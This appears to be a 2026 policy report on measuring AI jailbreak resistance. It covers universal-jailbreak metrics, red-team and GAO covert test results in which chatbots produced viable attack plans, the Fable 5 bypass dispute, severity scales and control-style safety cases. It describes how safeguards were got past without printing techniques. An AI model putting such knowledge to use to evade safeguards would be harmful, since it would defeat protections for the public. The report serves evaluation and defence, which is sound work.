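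If a team gives up after 300 hours, the result is only a lower bound on the time needed to break the safeguard, which could be 301 hours or 30,000. The measure also covers only the time it takes to discover a method of attack. A second attacker who gets the method from the first may need only minutes.

"Universal" also has no fixed meaning. In the tests of Anthropic's latest published classifiers, a universal jailbreak had to work on all eight target questions. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, requires success on more than 75% of the 72 requests in at least one of five subject areas. A jailbreak that worked on seven of the eight questions would fail Anthropic's test, although its success rate of 87.5% is above FAR.AI's threshold.

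Timm and colleagues measured how common universal jailbreaks are by assembling 1,000 attacks at random from a pool of mostly public techniques. Sixty-three of the attacks were universal against xAI's Grok 4.5, and 18 were universal against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. From these counts, the researchers calculate that an attacker who already has a toolkit like theirs would spend an average of about $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini. They found none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and for these models they report only a statistical lower bound on the cost.

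A cost in dollars is easier to compare with a real attacker's budget than a success rate. But a count of weaknesses can mislead when many of them are near-copies, since one patch might remove dozens. Timm and colleagues correct their cost estimates for this redundancy. Fixing 60 of 63 weaknesses makes a random search about 20 times less productive, but it doesn't hinder an attacker who already knows one of the remaining three.

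### How good the answer is

A model can comply with a harmful request and still give a poor answer. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named the loss of quality that a jailbreak causes. To measure it safely, they trained models to refuse questions on harmless subjects such as mathematics, where the correct answers are known. They then used eight jailbreaks to get past the refusals and marked the answers. The jailbreaks all worked on the models that refused mathematics, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

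Evidence from newer models suggests that developers cannot count on losses of that size as an extra layer of protection. Anthropic's researchers had already found that Claude Opus 4 lost much less under one attack than under another. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, using five sets of biology questions. More capable models lost less, and Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost very little under almost every attack. The paper concludes that developers should not rely on lost quality when they argue that a frontier model is safe.

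The result comes from one family of models and harmless biology questions. Answers about weapons might degrade differently. A developer that claims this protection should have to demonstrate it for its own model and the attacks in question.

Testers usually cannot check whether an answer to a harmful request is correct without doing something dangerous. Many instead check whether it contains the same elements as an answer from a model without safeguards. An answer could therefore score well despite containing an error that would ruin the attempt. In that case the measure overstates the danger, which is safer than understating it.

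### False alarms when attackers are rare

A safeguard that refuses everything would score perfectly on every measure of resistance to attack, so testers also send harmless requests. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes a widely used set of 450 prompts, which pairs harmless questions that sound dangerous with unsafe ones. The lab lists the test as saturated, meaning scores are now too high to distinguish the leading models. Oathout and colleagues count refusing a legitimate security request as a failure.

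Even a tiny rate of false alarms produces a lot of them at scale. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless requests, which is about the share of all live queries that Anthropic's latest published classifiers flagged. On a million harmless requests it blocks

1,000,000 × 0.0005 = 500.

Suppose the same traffic also contains 20 harmful requests and the classifier catches 18. With the 500 false alarms, that makes 518 alarms, of which 3.5% are real. Catching all 20 would raise that share only to 3.8%, while reducing the false alarms to 50 would raise it to about a quarter.

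The share of alarms that are correct depends on how many harmful requests are in the traffic, which developers do not know. With 2,000 harmful requests instead of 20, a classifier that caught 90% of them would be right in 78% of its alarms.

It is therefore reasonable to stop an answer because of one alarm, but a single alarm is weak grounds for closing an account. Repeated alarms on the same account are better evidence, but only if false alarms are spread randomly across users. If all 500 false alarms went to ten virologists, 50 each, those virologists would look a lot like determined attackers.

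### What zero successes in 300 attempts can show

Suppose testers make 300 attempts on a safeguard and none succeeds. The true success rate need not be zero. If it is *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)^300. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

If more than 1% of attempts to get past a safeguard would succeed, a run of 300 failures would be quite surprising. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, puts the upper bound on the success rate at roughly 3/*n* after *n* attempts without a success. Testers need about 3,000 attempts, all unsuccessful, to bring the bound down to 0.1%.

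All this assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of how the others turned out. Attempts in a real test often resemble each other. If the 300 attempts were 60 rewordings each of five ideas, and all rewordings of an idea fail together, the testers have only five independent attempts, for which the upper bound is 45%.

Attackers who adapt also break the assumption. Someone who has studied 299 failures is more likely to succeed on the next attempt than a beginner is on the first, so a rate estimated from early attempts does not carry over to later ones. Even a low success rate matters when a model has many users. If the true rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the bound, and 10,000 people try once each, about ten will succeed. If one of them posts the method online, everyone else can copy it.

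The calculation is sound when testers draw attacks at random from a defined collection. Timm and colleagues did roughly this and found no universal attacks against Fable 5 in 1,000 draws, which suggests that fewer than about 0.3% of the attacks in their pool are universal against it. But the bound applies only to that pool, and real attackers do not choose at random. When an experienced red teamer assembled 500 attacks from the same techniques, the share that were universal against Grok 4.5 rose from 6.3% to 77%. None of the 500 was universal against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which is better evidence that those two models' safeguards hold than the random search alone. Timm and colleagues did not test attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which they expect to be the most effective against the strongest safeguards.

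### A public benchmark: the Artificial Analysis Safety Index

For years, outsiders had no common test for comparing companies' safeguards. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers and researchers were using only 12 to evaluate state-of-the-art models by March 2024. On 1 December 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis made a new attempt at a common test, launching its Safety Index with results for 56 models.

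Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index with five components. Four are public evaluations, listed in the index as FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA. The firm developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. The first version covers areas such as offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The firm chose harms that almost everyone condemns, and left out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context.

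Each model gets harmful requests and harmless ones about the same type of harm. The index combines the share of harmful requests that the model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives the refusals more weight. Counting the harmless answers stops a model from getting a top score by refusing everything, but a combined score can hide large differences. For example, if the weights were 70% for refusals and 30% for harmless answers, a model that scored 90% on both would get 90 points. A model that refused 99% of harmful requests but answered only 69% of harmless ones would also get 90, though the difference would matter a great deal to a hospital choosing a model for its staff.

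Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, so any filters there count towards the score. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without separate safety classifiers. The comparison reflects what a motivated person would face, even if it may seem unfair to open models, because anyone who downloads a model can leave the filters out.

The index provides little evidence of how well a model resists determined experts, because its adversarial component uses common techniques. The firm plans to use more sophisticated ones in later versions. A model could score high even if a skilled team could find a universal jailbreak within a month, because the index does not measure how long such a team would need. A low score is more conclusive, since a model that fails against common techniques will also fail against experts.

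The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security testing company Gray Swan, comes closer to measuring real attacks. Gray Swan takes the attacks from public red-teaming competitions and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. The tracker reports the chance that a safeguard fails on a single attempt. In November 2026, that chance was 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons with Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and 1.4% for chemical weapons with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

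The 5.7% average could mean that every attack occasionally works or that a few attacks always work. An attacker should repeat the same attack in the first case and try different ones in the second. The developer's best response also differs, because a few reliable attacks are easier to patch than a widespread weakness.

### Why two testers get different numbers

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens careless use of attack success rates to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Both numbers may be correct, but they measure different things. The paper treats an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability that depends on what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacks pursue, and the conditions under which the attackers work. Two rates are comparable only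 if these match and each test measures its own probability accurately.

The attacker's skill can matter more than the choice of model. In FAR.AI's test, Gemini 3.1 Pro under expert attack had a far higher share of universal jailbreaks (46%) than Grok 4.5 under random attack (6.3%), although Grok was the weaker model whenever both faced the same attacker. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five subjects, the random attack's success rates still rose and fell closely with the expert's (rank correlation 0.93). Cheap automated testing may therefore be enough to show developers which weaknesses to work on, even if it badly understates how exposed a model is.

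Testers often have little **time**. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that, at one developer, the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had before a release was between two and three weeks. A few days can change a test's main result. Anthropic's public challenge in 2025 lasted seven days and would have produced no full success if it had ended after five.

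**Access** covers what testers know and what the developer lets them do. *The Attacker Moves Second* recommends giving human red teamers details of every defence in the system. Testers with that knowledge will find more than an outsider could in the same time, so their result understates how well the safeguards hold against today's attackers. But the result is less likely to go out of date if the details leak or someone works them out. Limits on the number of requests testers can make, and bans that real attackers could evade, make the safeguards look stronger.

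**Incentives** affect which weaknesses testers look for and report. A bounty that pays only for universal jailbreaks gives participants little reason to submit one that works on half the questions, although a real attacker might find it good enough. Someone who finds a strong jailbreak may also hope to sell it for more elsewhere. A developer's own staff don't have that incentive, but they may be under pressure to finish before a launch.

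The measured strength of a safeguard depends partly on how the test answers are graded. Most tests produce too many answers for people to read, so another language model grades them. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six automated graders on two sets of answers that people had already labelled. The graders use different definitions of success, and the choice of grader was an important source of variation in the results. JADES agreed best with the human labels overall.

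Timm and colleagues compared their grader with 600 human labels. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes, so the jailbreaks it reported are mostly real. But it missed 23.6% of the true successes, and 33% of those in biology. If it were equally likely to miss any success in biology, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would be recorded as working on 67% of them, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The effect is probably smaller in practice, because a grader is more likely to miss a vague answer than a detailed one. In the example of 300 failed attempts, the overall miss rate would raise the upper bound from about 1% to 1.3%.

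Testers also have to decide how many answers to collect for each prompt. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), researchers scored ten answers to each prompt, and for nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. A tester who collected only one answer to such a prompt could easily have judged the model safe when a second would have shown it to be dangerous. Chouldechova and colleagues found that changing a model's randomness setting left the average success rate mostly unchanged but greatly increased the differences between prompts. Counting the most successful of several answers also gives a higher rate than counting a single answer, so readers can't compare a report's figure with others unless the report states which method it used.

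### What a report has to disclose

Several groups have drawn up reporting standards for AI evaluations in general. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) covers tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, and criticises company reports that leave out comparisons with human performance. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks whether the tested version was the one released, and whether there were other runs that nobody reported. For a test of safeguards, a reader needs at least the following:

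- **System**: the exact version of the model and its safeguards, the settings, and any difference from what customers get. Timm and colleagues, for instance, state the reasoning level for each model, because models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer.
- **Requests**: how many there were, on what subjects, who wrote them, and whether the developer could have seen them beforehand.
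- **Attackers**: their number, experience, hours, budget and pay.
- **Access**: what the attackers knew about the defences, whether they received feedback, and what happened after a ban.
- **Success**: the definition, including how many requests a universal jailbreak must work on, and the grader's error rates against human labels.
- **Counting**: the number of attempts, how many tries each request got, and how the testers combined them.
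- **Results**: the best attack as well as the average, with a margin of error, and how much worse the answers were than an unprotected model's.
- **Harmless requests**: the share refused by the same version at the same settings.
- **Omissions**: tests that the company ran and did not publish, and whether it could veto publication.

The last item is the hardest for an outsider to check. A company that runs ten tests and publishes only the most flattering one can still answer every other item truthfully. Hiding the other results would be harder if an outside tester registered the plan with a third party before starting, because others could notice a registered test with no published result.

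Publishing the test requests would spoil the test and might spread dangerous ideas. A tester can instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file of requests, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An auditor who later sees the file in confidence can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that nobody swapped hard requests for easy ones after the results came in. *Evaluation Cards* asks that reports mention such fingerprints.

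## What adversarial tests of deployed models found

The UK AI Security Institute's red team found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report covers models released up to October 2025, and the team worked with most of the leading developers. The forbidden information obtained through the jailbreaks was about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would have given.

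The time needed varied widely. The table combines that report's results with figures that Davies, a member of the red team, gave in December 2025. All times are for experts.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes (earlier model) | Over 7 hours (later model) |
| One model, different harms | About 10 minutes (other harms) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |
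| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The time the red team needed rose roughly fortyfold, from 10 minutes to 7 hours, but part of the increase reflects routine patching of known weaknesses. The team broke the earlier model using a publicly known weakness but had to invent a new jailbreak for the later one. The earlier model would probably have taken longer to break if its developer had fixed that weakness. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack.

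The second row helps explain why public reports about jailbreaks conflict. A company can truthfully report strong protection against biological misuse while users post screenshots of the same model saying something vile, because the company put most of its effort into a narrow set of requests. Protection is uneven even within one category of misuse. The red team found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

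Davies calls the time to a jailbreak a "pretty rough metric". One difficulty is that his team developed more sophisticated attacks each time developers strengthened their defences, so the later model probably faced better attackers than the earlier one. If so, the fortyfold figure understates how much harder the later model would be to jailbreak for an attacker whose skills had stayed the same.

### Why investment matters more than capability

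More capable models were only slightly better at resisting attacks in a public competition that the institute ran with Gray Swan. When the institute compared models' resistance with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, the R² was 0.097, which means capability accounted for about 10% of the differences in resistance. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if the smaller models that monitor it have not improved as well.

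The comparison of different harms on one model is better evidence that investment matters than the weak correlation with capability, which is not enough by itself. The model was equally capable in both tests, so its general capability cannot explain why one jailbreak took 5 hours and the other 10 minutes. The institute attributes most of the progress to measures companies added deliberately, such as extra training, classifiers, and faster discovery and repair of jailbreaks.

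The same spending, however, protects against some harms better than others. The institute points out that a kind of misuse may be easier to block without annoying honest users if few harmless requests resemble it. Much legitimate security work resembles an attack, so a developer that spent as much on cybersecurity as on biology might still end up with weaker protection against cyber misuse.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5.1 fit the institute's view that capability does not bring safety with it. The company tested its models on single-message harmful requests in seven languages, with its extra production safeguards switched off. Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.7% of them, Anthropic reports, compared with 96.9% for the older and mostly less capable Fable 5. When the company added the standing instructions that the model receives on its consumer website, both versions reached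 99.5%. Those instructions made far more difference than the change of model. (Anthropic grades this test strictly, so some of the failures were answers that discouraged the harm but gave too much detail.)

The institute's jailbreak times are for models from 2024 and 2025. The evidence for a newer model, Fable 5, is indirect. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the UK institute, the US government, private organisations and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards before launch, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak for its cyber abilities.

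If that is right, the institute's run of successes may have ended, at least for cyber misuse and within the time its testers had. But the statement comes from Anthropic and does not separate the institute's testing hours from everyone else's. Anthropic also thinks somebody will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. When the institute tested leading open-weight models in July 2026, their safeguards offered almost no resistance. The gap between the best and worst defended models has probably widened since 2025.

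### A covert test of four chatbots

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, covertly tested the four most used chatbot platforms: Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. GAO described the tests in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, dated 16 October 2026.

With advice from experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario. Its staff then tried to get a plan from each platform and checked the results through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

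All four platforms produced plans that GAO judged viable, each in less than 12 hours. All four also applied safeguards, refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account, but GAO got past them every time using common techniques.

The platforms had evidently recognised that something was wrong, but their responses did not stop the testers. A refusal barely hinders a persistent user who can try again. GAO's summary table does not separate a single refusal from a suspended account, although a suspension would hinder an attacker much more.

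The test was covert, so nobody at the companies could prepare for it, which makes it more realistic in that respect than the UK institute's work with developers. The result is also more worrying because the techniques were common. Most criminals would be unable to match seven hours of work by a jailbreak specialist, but they might manage to use a familiar technique in a day.

GAO used four platforms and two scenarios but tested only four of the eight possible pairings. A platform that failed in the bombing scenario might have resisted in the grid scenario. GAO also identifies the platforms only by letter, so readers cannot tell which company's product did what. The results are enough to show that the problem extends across the industry, but they do not help a customer choose between products or show whether a particular company kept its promises.

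GAO did not fully compare the plans with what its staff could have put together from search engines, books and other sources. The test therefore shows that the safeguards failed, but not how much the chatbots added to what those sources offer. A viable plan may contain little that a determined person could not have found elsewhere in the same 12 hours. GAO also notes that the time would vary with the topic and the user's experience.

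GAO's choice of scenarios probably made the safeguards easier to get past, because neither scenario involved biological misuse, where developers have put much of their effort. The tests also took place before Anthropic launched Fable 5, which has stronger classifiers. The results are good evidence about the models the public could use in the spring of 2026, but they provide little evidence about the best defended subjects on the best defended models.

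GAO interviewed officials from all four companies, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (which makes Grok), and printed the companies' written comments. According to GAO, the officials generally said they would continue to improve the safety of their platforms. That reply is reasonable, but nobody could check it, because it includes no measure of improvement and no date. A promise to let GAO repeat the test on the same scenarios within a year and publish each company's results would have been more useful.

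### Why the government suspended Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model it said it had "made safe for general use". An AI hacker soon publicly claimed to have jailbroken it. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

The government acted on a different report, from Amazon researchers who had found a way around the model's cyber safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*. At about 5:20 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls. By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had shut off the model for everyone.

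The letter gives little explanation for its demands. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it required a licence before any foreign person could use Fable or Mythos. It relied on two legal powers, one covering emerging technologies essential to national security and the other covering items that might end up with foreign military intelligence services. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

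Any account of the reasons therefore depends on what each side said afterwards. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the fullest account for the administration. He wrote in a post, quoted in the ANI news agency's report *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026), that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had come forward with the jailbreak. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and "Dario refused". According to Sacks, the government then issued the controls reluctantly, and they had nothing to do with its earlier disputes with the company.

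Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's reaction to the concerns. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that another official told Politico the government used the controls only as "a last resort", after officials had spent hours pleading with the company to cooperate.

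Anthropic's version differs on the timing. A source at the company said Amodei and other executives spoke with the administration after it had told them controls were coming, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). If so, the company was contesting a decision officials had already made, whereas in the government's account it was turning down a request that could have prevented the decision.

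Both sides agree that a reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards set off the events, and Anthropic later confirmed that the report came from Amazon. Anthropic's unwillingness to withdraw the model seems to have been the other main reason, because officials emphasize it so heavily. A successful attack does not appear to have contributed. Anthropic said on 12 June that nobody had shown it even a worrying partial jailbreak that led to a harmful result.

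On 26 June, Commerce let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable 5, according to Webindia123's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the additional classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases.

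The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that the center's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, one part of the department thought highly of safeguards that had led another part to restrict the model.

### How serious the bypass was

The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a safeguard failure. Anthropic's argument depends on what it calls a safety margin. The company sets its cyber classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

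A jailbreak can therefore get past the classifier without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic calls such a jailbreak minor. It ranks narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour, between minor and universal ones. It classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June as minor.

Sacks found this hard to believe. He argued that Anthropic had itself promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon" that needed regulation, so it could hardly dismiss a jailbreak of its guardrails as not serious. The argument is effective against the company's marketing, but it is weaker as evidence about the bypass. The seriousness of a bypass depends on which abilities it releases, and a bypass of a dangerous model can release only harmless material.

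Most of the public evidence on that question favours Anthropic, including its finding that weaker models could find the same flaws. The Decoder reports that Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response wildly disproportionate and said that defenders use the technique.

But this evidence covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained, and their technique may be able to obtain more. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models. The direct way to find out whether it could is to try it on flaws that only such a model can find, preferably with a tester that neither side chose.

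The government also had to decide quickly. If the bypass had been as bad as officials feared, attackers could have kept using it for as long as the model stayed online. A temporary shutdown is a defensible response to that uncertainty, but a shutdown of more than two weeks, for a model with hundreds of millions of potential users, is harder to defend if the government could have checked within days whether other public models found the same flaws. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases but wants them to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

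### What "critical severity" means

Anthropic's draft severity scale, which runs from 0 to 4, offers a way to have this argument in advance, because the score depends on what a jailbreak adds to the tools available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have ranked as serious if it had let a model find the flaw that month, before any other tool could. Finding the flaw with a jailbroken model today would add nothing, because every scanner already detects it.

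The scale separates hacking skill from skill with language models. Capability gain depends on how much the output would help someone who already knows about hacking, while ease of weaponisation depends on how good the attacker must be at handling language models. A jailbreak might help an expert hacker enormously but be so hard to use that only a handful of people could make it work.

Reviewers might raise the calculated score if one of the outputs is alarming in itself, the developer cannot quickly fix the weakness, or an attacker could combine the jailbreak with others. Had the scale existed in early June, the two sides could at least have argued about a specific number. But a company under criticism for an incident is not ideally placed to write the scale for grading it. The involvement of Amazon, which reported the bypass, is some reassurance.

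The system card for Fable 5.1 makes one main claim about jailbreaks, which is that Anthropic had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, the scale's top grade, for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Claude Opus 5. Its example of a critical jailbreak is one that is universal, easy to discover and easy to turn into an attack, on a model that gives attackers a lot of help.

That claim could be true even if someone had found a jailbreak that unlocked everything. A technique scores 0 for discoverability if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. A jailbreak that few people knew about could therefore fall short of "critical", then become critical the day someone posted it online. The claim could also be true with any number of jailbreaks at level 3. A count of confirmed jailbreaks at each level would be more informative.

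The card does give some detail on outside tests of Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards:

| Tester | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 prompts | No output that an attacker could use as a weapon |
| Gray Swan, software flaws | Automated attacks on 24 scenarios | No working exploits, though the model identified flaws, as its policy allows |
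| Gray Swan, questions | Automated attacks on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries | Useful information for no harmful queries and two dual-use ones |

Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that Fable 5.1 had stayed within Anthropic's policy in all 11, and that only four sessions ended in a working exploit, all of which also needed a second model. The first conclusion depends on how Anthropic interprets its own policy, so it deserves more caution than the raw outcomes.

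The 74 hours are not directly comparable with the UK institute's 7, because the two teams attacked different models, looked for different kinds of harmful help and used different methods. Still, 74 hours of paid expert effort without a universal jailbreak is a strong result for a model that anyone can use. It does not show that 5.1 is safer than its predecessor, and the two versions were about equally robust in Anthropic's automated test, in which an attacking model gets up to 400 calls to complete a task such as building ransomware. Overall, Anthropic judges that jailbreaking the safeguards is "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

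### What a promise to "prevent" misuse can mean

"Every system falls" and "safeguards have improved greatly" can both be true, because experts may still find a way into every system but need much more time and effort to do it. Similarly, a safe can be rated for 15 or 30 minutes, which is how long it withstood skilled people with tools, and the rating doesn't imply that the safe is impossible to open.

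The time it takes to break a safeguard matters because many people will give up first. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people want to misuse a model, and that 900 would give up within an hour, 80 within a day, and 20 would keep trying for weeks. A safeguard that takes 10 minutes to break would stop few of them. One that takes two days would stop 980, but the other 20 would still get through, and they may be the people most capable of doing serious harm.

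The improvement is fragile too, because if one of the 20 posts the method online, the other 980 can use it. Outsiders therefore also need to know how long a jailbreak keeps working after it spreads.

A promise to prevent misuse, taken literally, is broken as soon as one person misuses the model. No system the UK institute had tested by late 2025 could have met that standard against its experts, and all four platforms GAO tested failed in at least one scenario. A company that makes this promise must either mean something weaker or be promising more than it can deliver. Anthropic was more careful in its explanations than in its launch slogan, saying that perfect resistance was probably impossible for any developer. It said it aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to detect and shut down successful ones quickly.

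That is a better promise, though it needs numbers. The test results also suggest some details it should include:

- **The harms it covers.** For one of the models that Davies described, an honest company could have advertised either 5 hours or 10 minutes.
- **The form of access.** Fable 5.1's own refusals were noticeably less reliable without the standing instructions from Anthropic's website, so a promise about the website may not hold for a business that builds its own product on the model.
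- **What counts as a breach.** The company could say, for instance, that a jailbreak at level 2 or above breaks the promise while one at level 0 does not. Without such a line, the government could treat Amazon's finding as a broken safeguard while Anthropic treated it as an expected nuisance.
- **What happens after a breach.** Besides setting deadlines for a fix, the company could state at what level of severity it will take the model offline until the fix is in place.

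It could also state how long the protection has to last. The UK AI Security Institute does not expect safeguards to stop all misuse, partly because building a model with any given ability keeps getting cheaper and some later models will be poorly defended. Strong safeguards on the leading models can instead create what it calls an adaptation buffer, the time between defenders learning of a dangerous ability and attackers being able to use it cheaply.

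The best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so safeguards may give defenders only a few months to prepare for some abilities. That can be enough time to repair important software, but developing and stockpiling a new vaccine would usually take longer. The same safeguard could therefore be adequate against one kind of misuse and inadequate against another, even if an attacker needed the same number of hours to get past it in each case.

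## From test results to a claim about risk

Skilled testers needed seven hours to find a universal jailbreak in one model that the UK AI Security Institute tested. A result like that is not enough to decide whether a developer should release a new model. Seven hours would deter someone who wants to save a few hours of reading, but it would hardly delay someone who expects to spend six months on a weapon. The decision also depends on how many people would try, how far they would get without the model, how much harm one success would do, and how soon the developer would notice the jailbreak and fix it.

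Extreme test results are easier to interpret than intermediate ones. For example, if getting past the safeguards takes more time than the model's help would save, an attacker has little reason to try. For intermediate results, UK AISI argues that developers need thresholds that link safeguard measurements to levels of risk.

A safety case uses evidence, such as test results, to argue that a system's risk stays below a stated level in a stated setting. Britain first formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and industries such as carmaking and healthcare have since adopted them.

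### Inability and control

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities, or because safeguards keep people from using those abilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) calls the first argument an inability case and the second a control case.

An inability case rests on tests of what the model can do without safeguards. If the model does badly on harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, it probably cannot help much with the dangerous ones either. Jailbreaks and stolen weights do not undermine such a case, because the model has no dangerous abilities for them to expose. But the testers have to be about as good as users at getting the most out of the model. *Safety Cases* (2024), the source of DeepMind's categories, warns that testers are unlikely to find the best way to combine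 the model with other software.

Once a model has dangerous abilities, the developer needs a control case, which relies on safeguards and security. The developer uses red teaming to test how well these hold. Shah and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that red teaming could measure how hard it was to reach a dangerous ability, but that relating that difficulty to overall risk needed more research.

### What the red team has to measure

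*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Joshua Clymer, Jonah Weinbaum and colleagues, works out a control case for an imaginary developer. It builds on the UK institute's five-step evaluation process and shows how test results lead to a release decision. The attackers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The developer must show that its model does not raise the expected harm from such attempts above a limit, *T*.

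Threat specialists first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask at each stage. The team that builds the safeguards never sees these requests, so it cannot tune the safeguards to the test. If the real requests are too dangerous to give to red teamers, the developer can substitute safer ones, but it must show that it trains the safeguards equally thoroughly to refuse both kinds.

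Red teamers then try to get the answers. They can take the requests in any order and use whatever a novice could use, including a cash budget. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). For each red teamer, this produces an evasion cost curve, which relates the time spent getting past the safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

The curve contains more information than a single time to jailbreak. Suppose a tester needs seven hours to jailbreak each of two models. On the first, the method then works for every later request. On the second, it works only once, and each further answer takes another seven hours. Both models have the same time to jailbreak, but getting a hundred answers takes seven hours of evasion on the first and 700 hours on the second.

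Account bans need a separate test. If the developer kept banning red teamers, they would spend less time looking for jailbreaks and the results would be more erratic. So in the main test, the developer only tells red teamers when it would have banned them, and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A different team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. Experts then adjust that figure to account for illegal methods the team cannot try. If a new account takes 10 hours and a red teamer triggers six bans, the developer adds 60 hours.

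Patching causes a similar problem. The imaginary developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. A red teamer with a new jailbreak could finish the whole set of requests before the next update, but a real novice could use only a few answers a day. The test therefore runs the update every 24 hours or after every three answers, whichever comes first.

Finally, the developer combines the adjusted curves and extends the result beyond the length of the test. This is hard to do well, which is one reason Clymer and colleagues prefer testing that continues for as long as the model is available.

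### The uplift model

To turn evasion costs into risk, the developer needs to estimate who would pay those costs and what they would achieve. Uplift, *U*, is the risk with the safeguarded model minus the risk with no model:

*U* = *R*ₚₒₛₜ − *R*ₙₒₙₑ

Each risk is the expected damage per year:

*R*ₙₒₙₑ = *aD* ∫ *p*ₙₒₙₑ(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

*R*ₚₒₛₜ = *aD* ∫ *p*ₚₒₛₜ(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

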